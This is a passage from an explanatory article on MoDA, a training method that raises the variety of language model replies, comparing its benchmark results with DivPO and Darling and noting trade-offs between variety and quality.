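The title comes from a test that asks a model 100 times to name a shade of blue. Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 after. Role numbers alone did much less, since measured variety with the same role prompts was 77% higher after training than before.

The main comparison shows large gains in both variety and accuracy, but variety was measured with role numbers and accuracy without them. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. On three other tests, both variety and accuracy were measured with role numbers.

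| | Distance between replies, before and after | Average quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *NoveltyBench*, open-ended requests | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench, scientific hypotheses | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience, ideas for research papers | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

NoveltyBench was the only benchmark where both variety and quality improved. On HypoBench, variety increased a lot and quality fell slightly, while on PreScience, quality fell and variety barely increased. When the model reasoned before answering, the distance on NoveltyBench rose further, to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

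MoDA also did better than DivPO and Darling in most of these tests. DivPO had higher general accuracy than Darling, the reverse of their order in the Llama experiment. Each team ranked its own method first, on different models and measures, so the order among these methods remains unsettled.

Without role numbers, MoDA had the highest average success within five and ten attempts on the general tests. Neither that result nor the quality averages show whether its best hypotheses or stories improved. *PRISM* (2026), which also makes variety available on demand, targets this problem because collapse makes "rare but stronger outputs harder to discover". It preserved variety during reinforcement learning on math and programming, where a checker can detect a rare success.

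An example from *Forty Shades of Blue* shows why variety in open-ended replies needs a separate check. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books. These included *The Great Gatsby* and a recent thriller, *The Night Fire*, which fits the request less well.
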